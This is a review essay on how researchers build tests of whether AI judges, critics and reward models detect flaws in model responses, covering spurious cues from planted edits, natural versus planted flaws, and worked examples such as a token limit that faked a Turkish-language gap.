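# Spurious cues in tests of flaw detection, and how to build flawed language-model responses that look natural

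## How a test with known flaws works, and how an evaluator can pass it without finding the flaw

Language models write code, medical advice and mathematical solutions that need checking. Many of the checkers are also AI models. A *judge* reads a response and returns a verdict or a grade, a *critic* describes the problems it finds, and a *reward model* gives a numerical score that developers use in training. People check responses too, sometimes with an AI assistant that points out possible mistakes. An *evaluator* is any of these checkers, human or AI.

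A *flawed response* contains at least one error that matters for the task, such as a false statement, an invalid step or a bug. To measure how well an evaluator catches these errors, researchers need to know in advance which responses are flawed and where. Otherwise, they can't tell whether the evaluator found an error or made a lucky guess. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) makes this case for three methods of supervising AI systems on problems that are hard to check: critics, debates in which two models argue before a weaker judge, and "prover-verifier games", in which a weaker model checks a stronger model's solution. According to the paper, most studies of these methods focused on whether the judge reached the right verdict, and much less on whether the judge found the real problem.

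An obvious source of flawed responses is *natural flaws*, the mistakes that models make while trying to answer correctly. But someone has to find and label each one, and the clinicians who assessed long medical answers for Recchia and colleagues reported spending a median of 29 minutes per question. Researchers also can't control where natural flaws occur, which makes controlled comparisons harder. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026), a study of how well people check model reasoning in six formats, gives this lack of control as its reason for inserting errors into correct reasoning, one per example.

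An error that a rule, a person or a model puts into a response on purpose is a *planted flaw*, and the edit that adds it is a *perturbation*. Planting flaws lets researchers choose which types of error to test and compare them. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) did this with eight types of clinical flaw. AI judges told flawed cases from sound ones much better when the flaw was a wrong patient identifier, dose, unit or code (0.83 to 0.93 on the study's measure of discrimination) than when it was a missing step or a misuse of clinical evidence (0.45 to 0.74).

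Researchers can score such a test in two ways. *Verdict scoring* records only whether the evaluator called the response flawed or correct. *Location scoring* records whether the evaluator identified the actual error or where it occurs. Either score needs to be reported with a *false-alarm rate*, the share of correct responses that the evaluator calls flawed, because an evaluator can catch every flaw by rejecting every response.

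A model can choose the right answer without fully identifying the flaw. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) showed models two versions of a proposed experiment, one with a planted flaw, and asked which was sounder. They then took the cases that a model got right in only one of the two presentation orders and audited the reasons it gave. Claude Haiku 4.5 fully identified the planted flaw in 75.7% of its cases, and Claude Opus 4.6 in 92.0%. In the rest, the reason given for the right choice was partly or wholly irrelevant.

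### One correct response, and the traces an edit can leave

In an invented example, someone asks a model how much syrup to give a child, and the model answers correctly: "The child weighs 20 kg and the dose is 15 mg per kg, so each dose is 300 mg. The syrup contains 50 mg per ml, so give 6 ml."

To plant a flaw, a researcher changes 300 mg to 450 mg. A careful researcher also changes the last clause to "give 9 ml" to match. The multiplication is then the only thing wrong, and an evaluator has to check it or know roughly how much a child of that size can take. If the edit is clumsier, an evaluator can pass the test more easily.

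| Trace | How the edited text reads | What an evaluator can notice without checking the dose |
|---|---|---|
| Visible seam | "... the dose is 15 mg per kg, so each Give 9 ml." | A sentence breaks off and an answer follows |
| Change of length or register | "... so it is important to note that each individual dose should accordingly amount to 450 mg." | One clause is longer and stiffer than the text around it |
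| Phrase that names the flaw | "... so, using the wrong multiplier, each dose is 450 mg." | The word "wrong" |
| Clash with unchanged text | "... so each dose is 450 mg. The syrup contains 50 mg per ml, so give 6 ml." | 450 mg of this syrup is not 6 ml |
| Improbable word | "... so each helping is 450 mg." | Hardly anyone measures medicine in helpings |

In *Evidence-Grounded Auditing of Identification Assumptions in Climate-Policy Causal Evaluations*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) describe building a system that looks for weak points in economic studies. They first planted each flaw by appending a sentence that stated it in the same phrases their detector searched for. With this mistake in the test, the detection rate was 1.000. After they rewrote the flaws without those phrases, a keyword detector caught two out of eleven.

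In code, a comment often gives the flaw away. The instructions for the bug-planting model in *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) rule out comments such as "introduce bug here" and leaving the original correct code in a comment. Real bugs can also carry such traces because of how a collection was put together. Prenner and Robbes (2025), in *Bogus Bugs, Duplicates, and Revealing Comments*, found that some buggy files in Defects4J, a widely used collection of bugs from Java projects, contain comments that programmers had written as part of the fix. In one project this affected 7 of 26 bugs. One comment, about handling years BC, sits exactly where the missing code belongs.

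Deleting text from a response can leave a visible seam. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) tested AI judges of mathematical reasoning partly by cutting off the last quarter of a solution's reasoning and pasting the final answer back on a new line. The judges accepted these solutions 3 to 8 percentage points less often than intact ones. Because the judges could have been reacting to the seam, the researchers treat even that small drop as an upper bound on the effect of the missing reasoning.

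Length is an old spurious cue in examinations for people. *The impact of item-writing flaws and item complexity on examination item difficulty* lists "longest option is correct answer" and grammatical clues among the item-writing flaws that favour "test-wise" students. In tests for AI, the long answer may be the wrong one. *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) reports that in HaluEval, a collection of true and made-up answers, the made-up answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3.

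An improbable word matters most when the evaluator is a language model, because the model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) it reads. A token's *surprisal* is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is high when the text is unexpected. In *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, Cetoli (2026) replaced the word "the" with random words such as "scarf" while models were writing their answers. In all 19 models, average surprisal over the eight tokens after each swap was higher than in an untouched answer, though the share of replies that mentioned an odd word ranged from 1% to 46%. These swaps are much cruder than a changed dose, and the models were writing rather than judging, but the result suggests that a model's probabilities can reflect an edit that the model never mentions. High surprisal doesn't prove that text was edited, since a model that can multiply 20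 by 15 will find the answer "450" improbable because it is false.

Many researchers now screen for traces left by inserting a flaw. Ebadian and colleagues kept their edits small (the median edit changes 2.0% of a proposal of about 1,050 words) and discarded pairs with unnatural prose or other giveaways. After early trouble, Zhang and colleagues added an automatic check that fails if a flawed version contains the telltale phrases listed for its flaw. Such screens can still miss traces that nobody anticipated.

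### When a clash is a fair clue

Clashes need more care than the other traces, because finding contradictions is a large part of an evaluator's job. The response that says 450 mg and then 6 ml contains two clashes. The first is between the stated dose of 450 mg and the 300 mg that a 20 kg child needs at 15 mg per kg. This is the planted flaw, so an evaluator who finds it deserves to pass. The second, between 450 mg and 6 ml, exists only because the researcher changed the dose without changing the volume to match.

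A workable way to tell fair clues from by-products of the edit is to carry the error through the rest of the response, as if the model had produced the 450 mg figure itself, and check which inconsistencies remain. The first remains, so it is a fair clue, but the second disappears, so it came from the edit.

Taşaltı and colleagues ran essentially this test on 720 correct solutions. In one version they changed only the final answer, so it clashed with the reasoning. In another they put the same wrong number everywhere the right one had appeared, so the reasoning agreed with the wrong answer. One judge, V4-Flash, accepted 18% of the clashing solutions and 25% of the consistent ones. Another, Qwen3.6, accepted 34% and 54%, so a good part of its apparent success at catching wrong answers came from detecting the mismatch. The third judge, a much smaller model, accepted fewer of the consistent solutions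 (62%) than of the clashing ones (71%).

Evaluators also don't use every contradiction in a text, so the presence of one shows only that an evaluator could have used it. When the same researchers changed one number in the middle of the reasoning, so that the surrounding steps no longer supported it, all three judges accepted the altered solutions about as often as the unaltered ones.

What counts as fair also depends on what the test is for. Models do sometimes contradict themselves, and a hospital that wants a tool to catch copying slips would count the 6 ml as fair. Researchers in educational testing have dealt with this question for decades. Messick (1995), in *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, used the term "construct-irrelevant easiness" for clues that let people answer correctly in ways unrelated to the ability being tested, and called the question of what is irrelevant "tricky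 and contentious". His example was skill in communicating mathematical ideas, which is arguably irrelevant to a test of mathematical knowledge but belongs in a test of a broader "mathematical power".

### Spurious cues, and two comparisons that are easy to confuse

A *spurious cue* is a feature that marks flawed responses in the test set but isn't the flaw itself, and may not mark flawed responses in use. The stiff wording in the table is an example, because the 450 mg sentence would still be wrong in plain English and the 300 mg sentence would still be right in stiff English. But if only the edited responses are stiff, an evaluator can do well on the test by objecting to stiffness.

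*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) illustrates the same separation with restaurant reviews. If the reviewers in a data set like pizza and dislike sushi, the word "pizza" predicts a positive review, yet swapping the food leaves the sentiment of a given sentence unchanged. The prediction fails when the reviewers change. Almost any word will correlate with the label to some degree, so a correlation alone does not make a cue spurious. Eisenstein argues that any meaningful definition of a spurious cue requires knowing enough about the task to say which features could change the right answer.

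Discussions of spurious cues often conflate two comparisons. The first compares flawed responses with correct ones in the same test, to check whether some cue reveals the label. Researchers typically do this with a *surface-only baseline*, a simple detector that uses only features such as length or word counts and cannot check correctness. They often report its success as an *AUROC*, the chance that a detector ranks a random flawed item above a random correct one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The second compares planted flaws with natural ones, to check whether the test is realistic. This property is called *distributional naturalness*, meaning how closely responses with planted flaws match naturally flawed ones in wording and in the kinds of error they contain.

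A test can do well on one comparison and badly on the other. If a program adds 150 to a number in every tenth response and carries the change through the rest of the response, the flawed responses won't stand out by length or style, but no model makes mistakes that way. A test made entirely of natural flaws is as realistic as possible but may still have a giveaway. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that models' wrong answers tend to be longer than their right ones. An evaluator could use length to pick out those models' wrong answers, but this might not work for the next model.

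Planted flaws can also be easier to detect than natural ones for reasons other than surface cues. *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?* (2026) tested a system that decides whether to withhold answers a model has drawn from a database. The system withheld 70% to 90% of answers with planted errors of the kinds only an AI judge could check, but only 43.7% of the wrong answers the model had really produced. The comparison is imperfect because the system also withheld about a third to two-fifths of the correct answers before errors were planted in them, so both figures overstate how well it detected errors.

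### How a cue can reverse a ranking

Suppose an evaluator can catch a flawed response by two routes. With probability *h* it finds the flaw itself. With probability *q*, independently, it reacts to a cue. The evaluator misses the response only when both routes fail, which happens with probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*), so under verdict scoring

observed detection = 1 − (1 − *h*)(1 − *q*).

In this invented example, evaluator A has *h* = 0.3 and *q* = 0.5, and evaluator B has *h* = 0.4 and *q* = 0.1. Out of 100 flawed responses, A finds the flaw in 30 and reacts to a cue in 35 of the other 70, for a score of 0.65. B finds the flaw in 40 and reacts to a cue in 6 of the other 60, for a score of 0.46. Anyone choosing by score would choose A, even though B catches more flaws when the cues are absent, 40 in 100 compared with 30 for A.

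The reversal happens because the two evaluators differ in how much they use the cue. If both had *q* = 0.5, A would score 0.65 and B would score 0.70, which is the right order, but the gap between them would be halved. So a test with cues can still rank evaluators correctly if they all use the cues equally, though that is a strong assumption when comparing, say, a language model with a programmer.

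The false-alarm rate doesn't reveal this problem, because correct responses that nobody has edited contain no seams. An evaluator that reacts to seams therefore doesn't flag them and looks precise. Exposing it requires a *neutral edit*, which is made by the same process as the perturbation but leaves the response correct, such as a stiff rewording that keeps the 300 mg. With data from such controls, a researcher can estimate *q* and use it to work out *h*.

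Location scoring helps, but an evaluator that reacts to the word "helping" can still point to the right sentence without doing the multiplication. The cue may also lead the evaluator to check that sentence and find the error. In that case the two routes are not independent, and the formula no longer holds.

### Three positions

Some researchers plant flaws because they think knowing each error's type and location justifies some artificiality. Others would use only natural flaws, because evaluators will encounter those in use and nobody can be sure that planted flaws resemble them. A third approach is to plant flaws and then try to make them look natural, hoping to keep the known error while removing the traces of editing.

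The papers disagree about whether surface features reveal which responses are flawed, which controls can distinguish finding a flaw from noticing an edit, whether results on planted flaws also hold for natural ones, and whether AI models find flaws more easily when an AI model wrote them.

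## The case for planting flaws in correct responses

The main argument for planting flaws is that natural ones are hard to collect. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built HaluCheck, a test collection of nearly 43,000 items in English and Chinese. They first considered labelling the mistakes in ordinary model responses, but decided against it because such mistakes are fairly infrequent, appear unpredictably, vary between models and cost a lot to annotate.

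Natural failures can be rare. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues (2026) tested AI assistants on questions about meeting transcripts. When the researchers chose at random what kind of reasoning to test, 2.9% of the questions produced a bad answer. They also planted errors in 239 good answers. To collect 239 natural failures at the random rate, they would have had to ask and grade more than 8,000 questions. A search that learned from earlier failures raised the yield to 7.1%, but a sample collected that way over-represents the kinds of failure the search learned to look for.

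Labelling can be the bigger problem. *OptArgus* (2026) describes a system for finding mistakes in the mathematical models that AI writes for optimisation problems. A single natural output may contain several interacting mistakes, and even experts struggle to agree on a mistake's subtype. The natural part of its benchmark therefore relies on expert judgments of whole outputs, without a label for each error.

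Researchers who plant a flaw know what it is and where it is, so they can grade attempts to find it. For each HaluCheck item, Qiu and colleagues record the original wording, the altered wording, the position of the change, the type of error and how obvious they meant it to be. They can also make new items at any time, which helps if the old ones have leaked into the training data of the models they want to test.

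### What a known error makes possible

Khairy and colleagues used planted errors to find out what their AI evaluator tends to miss. They started with answers the evaluator had scored at least 4 out of 5 for both faithfulness and completeness. GPT-5.2 then put one factual error into each answer, named its type and quoted the transcript passage that contradicted it. A program confirmed that the quoted passage existed. The researchers counted an error as detected if the evaluator then scored the altered answer 3 or less on either measure.

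| Planted error | Number planted | Number detected | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong time or order of events | 12 | 12 | 100% |
| Statement given to the wrong speaker | 95 | 93 | 97.9% |
| Claim reversed | 58 | 55 | 94.8% |
| Invented detail | 18 | 15 | 83.3% |
| Changed number | 56 | 44 | 78.6% |

The evaluator caught 91.6% of errors overall, but it missed changed numbers about ten times as often as swapped speakers. That difference would matter to someone who relies on it for budget meetings. The perfect score for temporal errors is weaker evidence because there were only 12 of them. An evaluator that catches 78.6% of such errors would catch all 12 about one time in 18.

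The study has other limits. GPT-5.2 both wrote the errors and ran the evaluator. The evaluator had already approved every source answer, so this test can't measure a false-alarm rate. Researchers can also control only the types of error they think of planting, and the five types here leave out the most common natural failure the study found, which was turning a vague remark in the meeting into a confident claim (27.3% of failures).

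Within those types, though, the control can be very precise. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) describes a set of 2,092 items, with 523 for each of four error types, balanced across subjects such as medicine, law and mathematics. If a judge does worse on one type, it can't be because most examples of that type happened to be about law.

Planting can also expose a blind spot that ordinary outputs would rarely reveal. For one of its planted faults, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* deleted a laboratory check from 38 otherwise correct records of an AI agent working with patient files. The benchmark's own grader accepted all 38, while a rule-based checker caught every one and the AI judges caught 95% on average. Among 587 unaltered runs that the grader had accepted, the checker found only nine in which the agent had failed to look up a necessary result. The problem occurs naturally,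 but nine cases would be too few to compare six judges reliably.

Severity is harder to control than type or position. The clinical study used rules to assign four levels of potential harm, so it could show that one judge, the medically trained MedGemma 27B, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses while the other five judges missed none. But no clinician had reviewed the levels. HaluCheck's levels describe how easy an error should be to spot. On the factual texts, models detected 87.5% of the "obvious" errors, but they detected more of the "subtle" ones (81.6%) than the "moderate" ones (76.7%).

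### Is a low score on planted flaws still bad news?

People who plant flaws answer the worry about spurious cues with what can be called the lower-difficulty argument. If a clumsy edit makes a flaw easier to notice, then an evaluator that still misses it must be very bad at finding flaws.

The formula from the previous section gives an observed detection rate of *h* + *q*(1 − *h*), so reacting to cues (*q*) can raise the observed rate above the rate of finding the flaw itself (*h*) but can't lower it. The observed rate is therefore an upper bound on the evaluator's real ability to find planted flaws. If planted flaws are no harder to find than natural ones, it is also an upper bound on the evaluator's ability to find natural flaws.

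A result in *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) fits this reasoning well. Several medical benchmarks score answers with a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI grader checks one at a time. The researchers had a model insert one medical error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed contraindication, and scored both versions. On all three benchmarks, the most common outcome was a tie, and in some pairs the flawed answer scored higher. The best AUROC was 0.599, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

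Some of those errors may have been harmless. Twelve reviewers, mostly doctors and medical students, examined a sample and judged in 80.3% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Even if the rubrics did no better than chance on the other fifth, a rough calculation gives an AUROC of about 0.62 on the errors that matter, which is still poor. Similarly, in *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, four AI judges labelled at most about a third of the planted conceptual defects as errors. Spurious cues can't easily explain failures like these.

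Some evidence also supports the premise that planted flaws are easier to detect. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models as reviewers of code that describes digital circuits. Each of 42 circuits had a correct version, a version with a real bug (usually made by a code-writing model) and a version with a bug planted by a single small change. In 504 verdicts on each kind of bug, the reviewers missed 28 real bugs and 9 planted ones. The database study in the previous section also suggests that planted flaws are easier to detect.

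These numbers also show why the argument doesn't help when scores are high. A hardware team that relied on the planted bugs would expect its reviewers to miss about 1.8% of bugs, but they actually miss 5.6%. A ceiling of 98% is compatible with almost any true rate below it. Developers usually run such tests hoping for a high score, but the argument is useful only for low scores, which they are least likely to advertise.

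The argument also does not justify ranking evaluators. In the earlier invented example, the scores of evaluators A and B were both valid ceilings, but ranking the two by those scores gave the wrong order.

Planted errors can still rank models correctly, but showing that they do takes separate evidence. Qiu and colleagues compared 14 models' accuracy on HaluCheck with their accuracy on sets of natural errors. The correlation was 0.95 for English factual texts and 0.87 for Chinese ones, so the planted errors ranked those models much as natural errors did. For English records of AI agents at work, it was only 0.17. One likely reason is that 13 of the 14 models scored between 65% and 73% on the planted version, so there was little difference to rank them by. For the same records, the correlation for recall, the share of flawed records that a model detected, was 0.87.

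Most seriously, a cue can make a flawed response look better, which the formula doesn't account for. For example, the made-up answers in HaluEval are much longer than the true ones, so a judge that treats length as a sign of quality would choose them more often. If an evaluator notices the flaws in 60 of 100 flawed responses but passes 20 of those 60 because the writing seems thorough, it scores 0.40, and the score is no longer an upper limit on the share of flaws it notices.

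Even without a misleading cue, a low verdict score can understate what an evaluator noticed. In the clinical study, a review of 40 "safe" verdicts found nine in which the judge wrote that a reported value contradicted the patient's record but passed the case anyway. In those nine cases the judge detected the flaw but made the wrong decision, which is still a bad result for a safety tool.

A low score can also come from items that aren't flawed at all. In Mahmud, three circuits from one code generator worked correctly but failed their tests because of how the simulator handled a delay. With these circuits counted as bugs, most models missed 30% to 50% of that generator's bugs, which at first looked like a blind spot. The three circuits accounted for all of these apparent misses, and without them, nine of the twelve models missed none of the generator's bugs. These failures were natural, not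 planted, so any test can include mislabeled items. But planting adds another step that can go wrong, and the results can look very convincing when it does.

### How a five-token limit created a language gap

The clearest example comes from *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (Ballı, 2026), which aimed to measure the biases of AI judges in Turkish and English. For the Turkish items, a model read a short Wikipedia passage and wrote one answer faithful to it and one that contradicted it. Three judges, from the DeepSeek, Gemini and GLM families, then chose between the two. The English items came ready-made from HaluEval.

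GLM scored about 0.64 on the Turkish items that DeepSeek wrote and 0.96 on the English ones. The paper calls this measure "selection accuracy", but its methods section defines it as how often a judge makes the same choice when the answers' labels change from A and B to 1 and 2. Either way, GLM seemed to have serious trouble with Turkish.

Ballı then increased the number of items from 50 to 500, and the gap remained, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.60 to 0.68 for GLM's score. The other two judges scored 0.85 and 0.99, which matched separate measurements of each model's Turkish ability. Ballı ruled out one common explanation, because GLM didn't split Turkish words into more pieces than the other models did. Technical reports on GLM's model family suggested another explanation, that it was trained on relatively little text in languages other than Chinese and English.

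In a controlled experiment, Ballı had Gemini write the Turkish items instead of DeepSeek and kept the judges and the task the same. GLM's score rose from 0.61 on 200 DeepSeek items to 1.00 on the Gemini items. This looked like a real interaction between the model that writes the errors and the model that judges them, and Ballı took it to be the paper's central result.

Ballı then read some of the items. In 81.0% of cases, DeepSeek's supposed wrong answer was only the start of a pleasantry, roughly "Of course, here", cut off mid-word. Another 12.2% repeated the correct answer exactly, so the judges were comparing two identical answers, and the remaining 6.8% were other fragments.

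The cause was a limit of five tokens per reply in the code that called models both to judge and to write. Five tokens is enough for a judge to reply "A" or "B", but the limit cut off DeepSeek's answers after about two words. Calls to Gemini as a writer went through different code without the limit, which is why changing the writer appeared to fix GLM.

Ballı raised the writing limit to 300 tokens and told the models to leave out pleasantries. The share of usable wrong answers rose from zero to 98.8%, and GLM's score on DeepSeek's items rose to 1.00. The language gap and the interaction between writer and judge both disappeared.

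This is a counterexample to the lower-difficulty argument, because the traces of a faulty process made the test harder. GLM's low score did not show that GLM was a poor judge. The ranking of the three judges was also wrong, even though it agreed with outside evidence of how well they know Turkish.

The same fault distorted another finding, though that one was real. Ballı had also measured whether judges prefer an answer with a bullet point in front of it to the same answer in plain text. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when the Turkish answer was one or two words long, and 81% of the time when it had 16 words or more. GLM preferred bullets at both lengths, though less strongly for long answers, and Gemini almost never preferred them. The size of these preferences, and in DeepSeek's case their direction, depended on text length, which the token limit had changed. Ballı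 could not have worked out from the overall scores alone which of the two findings to keep.

### Which edits a program can check

Ballı argues that the important difference is how easily someone can discover such a fault. Software engineers use the term "test oracle" for a mechanism that decides whether a program's output is correct. When a fixed rule creates the flaw, for instance by changing the first number in a sentence, the rule also provides the oracle. A program can reapply it to the correct text and compare the result with the stored item, character by character. When a model writes a wrong answer from scratch, there is no rule to reapply. An answer that was cut off may look just like a short one, so someone has to read it to tell.

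To test this, Ballı wrote a program to change the first number in each of 50 Turkish sentences, and deliberately included a fault that made it silently skip 20 of them. A string comparison correctly sorted all 50 into changed and unchanged, with no human reading and no calls to a model.

That result was close to guaranteed, since a skipped edit leaves two identical strings. The same comparison would also have caught the 12.2% of DeepSeek's wrong answers that repeated the correct one. As for the rest, Ballı had already noticed that DeepSeek's wrong answers averaged about two words and Gemini's about 45, but had explained the difference away by arguing that very short answers give a judge little to go on, so the judge weakest in Turkish would suffer most. Part of the trouble was that this explanation was plausible. A simple automatic check on length would have flagged the difference.

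A string comparison also can't show that an edit created a flaw. If a rule changes "300 mg" to "0.3 g" in the syrup example, the strings differ but the dose is still right. The comparison confirms that the edit happened as intended, but someone still has to check that the new text is false.

Many planted flaws fall between Ballı's two designs, because a model makes a limited edit to an existing response. Farrow and colleagues require the model to declare its changes, and a program checks that those changes alone turn the original answer into the flawed one. If an item fails, they allow one more attempt before discarding it. This check would catch a truncated response. The more useful distinction may therefore be between editing a known text and writing a new one, whether a rule or a model does the editing or writing.

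Even with these checks, people still have much to review. Qiu and colleagues inspected samples of their model-edited items and judged about 98% of the edits to factual texts valid, but only 84.1% of the edits to the Chinese agent records. Agent records are harder to edit because the rest of the record has to stay coherent after one step goes wrong.

### How many items to read

For wrong answers that a program can't check, Ballı recommends reading 15 to 20 raw items from each combination of writing model, language and prompt before calculating any result, since a fault may affect only one combination. Researchers should also report the average length of the items, how many copy the correct answer, and how many are fragments or open with a pleasantry. If 10% or more of the items in a group are broken in these ways, researchers should fix the process or drop that group.

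The number to read comes from a short calculation. If a share *p* of the items is faulty, the chance that *n* randomly chosen items are all sound is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be confident at level *C* of seeing at least one faulty item, a researcher needs this chance to be no more than 1 − *C*, which gives

*n* ≥ ln(1 − *C*) / ln(1 − *p*).

If 30% of the items are faulty and the researcher wants 99% confidence of seeing at least one faulty item, the number to read is ln(0.01)/ln(0.7) = −4.605/−0.357 = 12.9, which rounds up to 13. In Ballı's case every DeepSeek item was faulty, so reading one would have been enough.

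Rarer faults take much more reading to find. At a fault rate of 10%, the formula gives 44 items, and someone who stops at 20 has a 12% chance of seeing nothing wrong. The calculation also assumes that the reader recognises a faulty item on sight, which is easy with half a word of Turkish but much harder with a subtle, supposed medical error that turns out to be true. Ballı admits to trusting HaluEval's reputation instead of reading the English items from it in this way.

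Ballı doesn't recommend planting flaws by rule in every study. Such flaws can be "distributionally unnatural", they cover only the kinds of error that someone programmed, and they reflect that person's assumptions about what counts as wrong. For a study that needs fluent, natural mistakes, Ballı calls a rule-built answer "the wrong tool".

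## The case for using only flaws that models make on their own

Some researchers reject planted flaws because an evaluator in use will face mistakes that models make when asked for a correct answer. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, write that artificial mistakes "cannot evaluate error detection in realistic settings". For the same reason, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, chose not to inject errors or edit correct solutions when they collected AI solutions to recent olympiad problems to test how well other models can check them.

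The argument depends on how closely a natural flaw fits the text around it. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a model had to find an angle between 0° and 180° with the same cosine as 568°. The model correctly subtracted 360° to get 208° and noted that cosine is symmetric about 180°. But it wrote this symmetry as cos θ = cos(180° − θ) instead of cos θ = cos(360° − θ). The remaining steps follow from the wrong identity and lead to 28° instead of 152°.

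Someone planting an error here might well have changed a number, whereas the model gave a wrong formula for a true fact, offered a reason for it, and built later steps on it. Planted errors often fit the surrounding text less well. For *Beyond Imitation* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, a model inserted contradictions into scientific papers. People who read 50 of the insertions rated 34% as incoherent with the neighbouring sentences, though only 8% as obviously AI-written.

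Natural flaws also include kinds that nobody thought to plant. Participants in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* could classify an error as a missing step or irrelevant reasoning, among other options, but the researchers had planted only wrong calculations and false premises. Human mistakes also can't simply stand in for model mistakes. Programmers surveyed for *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) reported that the bugs in model-written code generally differ from the ones people make, except for misread instructions and missed corner cases.

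### Keeping the answers that fail

The easiest way to collect natural flaws is to give a model many questions with known answers and keep the incorrect responses. For code, tests serve as the answer key.

An answer key covers only the final answer, however. Zheng and colleagues gathered solutions from 12 models and had experts mark the earliest wrong step in each. Among solutions with the right final answer, 3.5% contained a faulty step for grade-school problems, and 51.8% did in the hardest of the four problem sets. Anyone who relied on the key alone would label these flawed solutions correct and record a false alarm whenever an evaluator rightly objected to one.

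The key can also be wrong, and filtering concentrates its mistakes. Suppose that the key is wrong on a share *e* of the questions and the model is right on a share *a*, independently. Leaving aside questions that both get wrong, the share of supposed flaws that are really correct answers is

*ea* / (*ea* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *a*)).

If the answer key is wrong on 3% of questions and the model answers 85% correctly, about 15% of the responses collected as flawed are actually correct. If the model's accuracy improves to 97%, that share rises to half.

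Recchia and colleagues faced doubtful labels of this kind in Adversarial MedQA, one of the five sets in FindTheFlaws (three of the others contain planted flaws). It has 319 questions from medical exams, each with five options. The researchers chose 255 of them, or 80%, because GPT-4's answer differed from the answer key, and 64 because it matched. Two clinicians then assessed each answer without seeing the key.

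The two clinicians assigned to each question agreed with each other only 60.8% of the time. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither chose the answer in the key. The question may have been too hard, the key may have been wrong, or the clinicians, many of them based in the UK, may have followed different practice from the American examiners. Recchia and colleagues flagged these 97 questions as unreliable and reported results only for the other 222.

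Knowing how the researchers had selected the questions may also have affected the clinicians' labels. For the last 170 questions, the researchers told the clinicians that the model had got only 20% of the set right. One clinician, who worked on all the questions, agreed with GPT-4 on 69.1% of the earlier ones but 57.6% of the later ones, and agreed with the answer key more often on the later ones. This clinician may have given GPT-4's fluent explanations too much credit before the warning. The clinicians who gave second opinions, as a group, showed no such change.

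Another difficulty is that 160 of the 222 reliable items are flawed. An evaluator that rejected every item would be 72% accurate, while a separate group of clinicians who took the test scored 57.7%.

### Right and wrong answers from the same model

Models differ in tone and layout as well as in how often they are right. If a weak model wrote most of the wrong answers in a test, an evaluator could pass by recognising the writer. In Hard2Verify, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote 72 of the 200 solutions, and only four of those were entirely right. Claude's solutions also have the most steps. An evaluator that recognised them and rejected them all would be correct on 94% of them.

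AI judges react to style. *Preference Leakage* (2025) examines judges' bias towards models trained on text from a model related to the judge. After another model rewrote the responses to remove their style, the measured bias fell from 17.5% to 9.0% in one comparison and from 18.8% to 14.6% in another, but rose from 2.3% to 3.3% in a third.

In *JudgeBench*, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) deal with this by taking both answers from one model. They sampled several GPT-4o answers to each hard question in a set covering general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding, and checked the answers automatically. They dropped every question that GPT-4o always got right or always got wrong. From the rest they built 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer to the same question.

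Some responses had failed the automatic check only because of their format, which would have let a judge pick them out by layout. So the researchers had GPT-4o-mini grade every response regardless of format, and discarded those on which the two checks disagreed.

Each judge compared every pair of answers twice, once in each order. It got credit for a pair only if it preferred the right answer at least once and never preferred the wrong one. With the better of two prompts, GPT-4o scored 56.6%. Tan and colleagues compare such scores with 50% for random guessing, but a judge that picked an answer at random each time, independently, would pick the right one both times for only 25% of pairs.

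This method puts the model that wrote the answers at a disadvantage, because the test contains only questions it sometimes gets wrong. To measure the effect, Tan and colleagues built another 270 pairs from Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers.

| Judge | Score on GPT-4o's answers | Score on Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 56.6% | 53.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.3% | 44.8% |

Whether Claude is the better or worse judge depends on the set. The gaps between the other judges were similar on both sets, so a researcher can still use such pairs to compare models that didn't write them.

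Pairing two answers from the same model to the same question removes the writer's identity and the question's difficulty as cues. But it doesn't remove cues that appear when the model makes a mistake. The model may then write more, hedge or repeat itself, and a judge can notice this without following the argument. Wrong answers are often longer, as noted earlier, and Tan and colleagues' procedure doesn't match the two answers for length. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (2026) therefore overstates what JudgeBench does when it says the test forces judges to analyse the answers instead of relying on length or formatting.

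### When experts have to read everything

Many tasks have no answer key, so someone has to read the responses. Hard2Verify took more than 500 hours of human work for 200 solutions, or about two and a half hours each.

The fifth set in FindTheFlaws, called CELS, is an example of such close reading. It covers contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, a constructed language with a formal grammar. Two OpenAI models each wrote one argument for each of the two possible answers to 113 questions, 452 arguments in total. At least two people with relevant expertise then checked every sentence.

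The reviewers judged 2,057 of the 4,843 sentences correct and 1,896 flawed. They disagreed about the other 890, which Recchia and colleagues left out of the scoring. Sentence-level labels are valuable because they provide correct and flawed sentences from the same argument, with the same writer and topic. But leaving out 18% of the sentences probably makes the test easier than the real task, since an evaluator in use can't skip sentences that experts disagree about.

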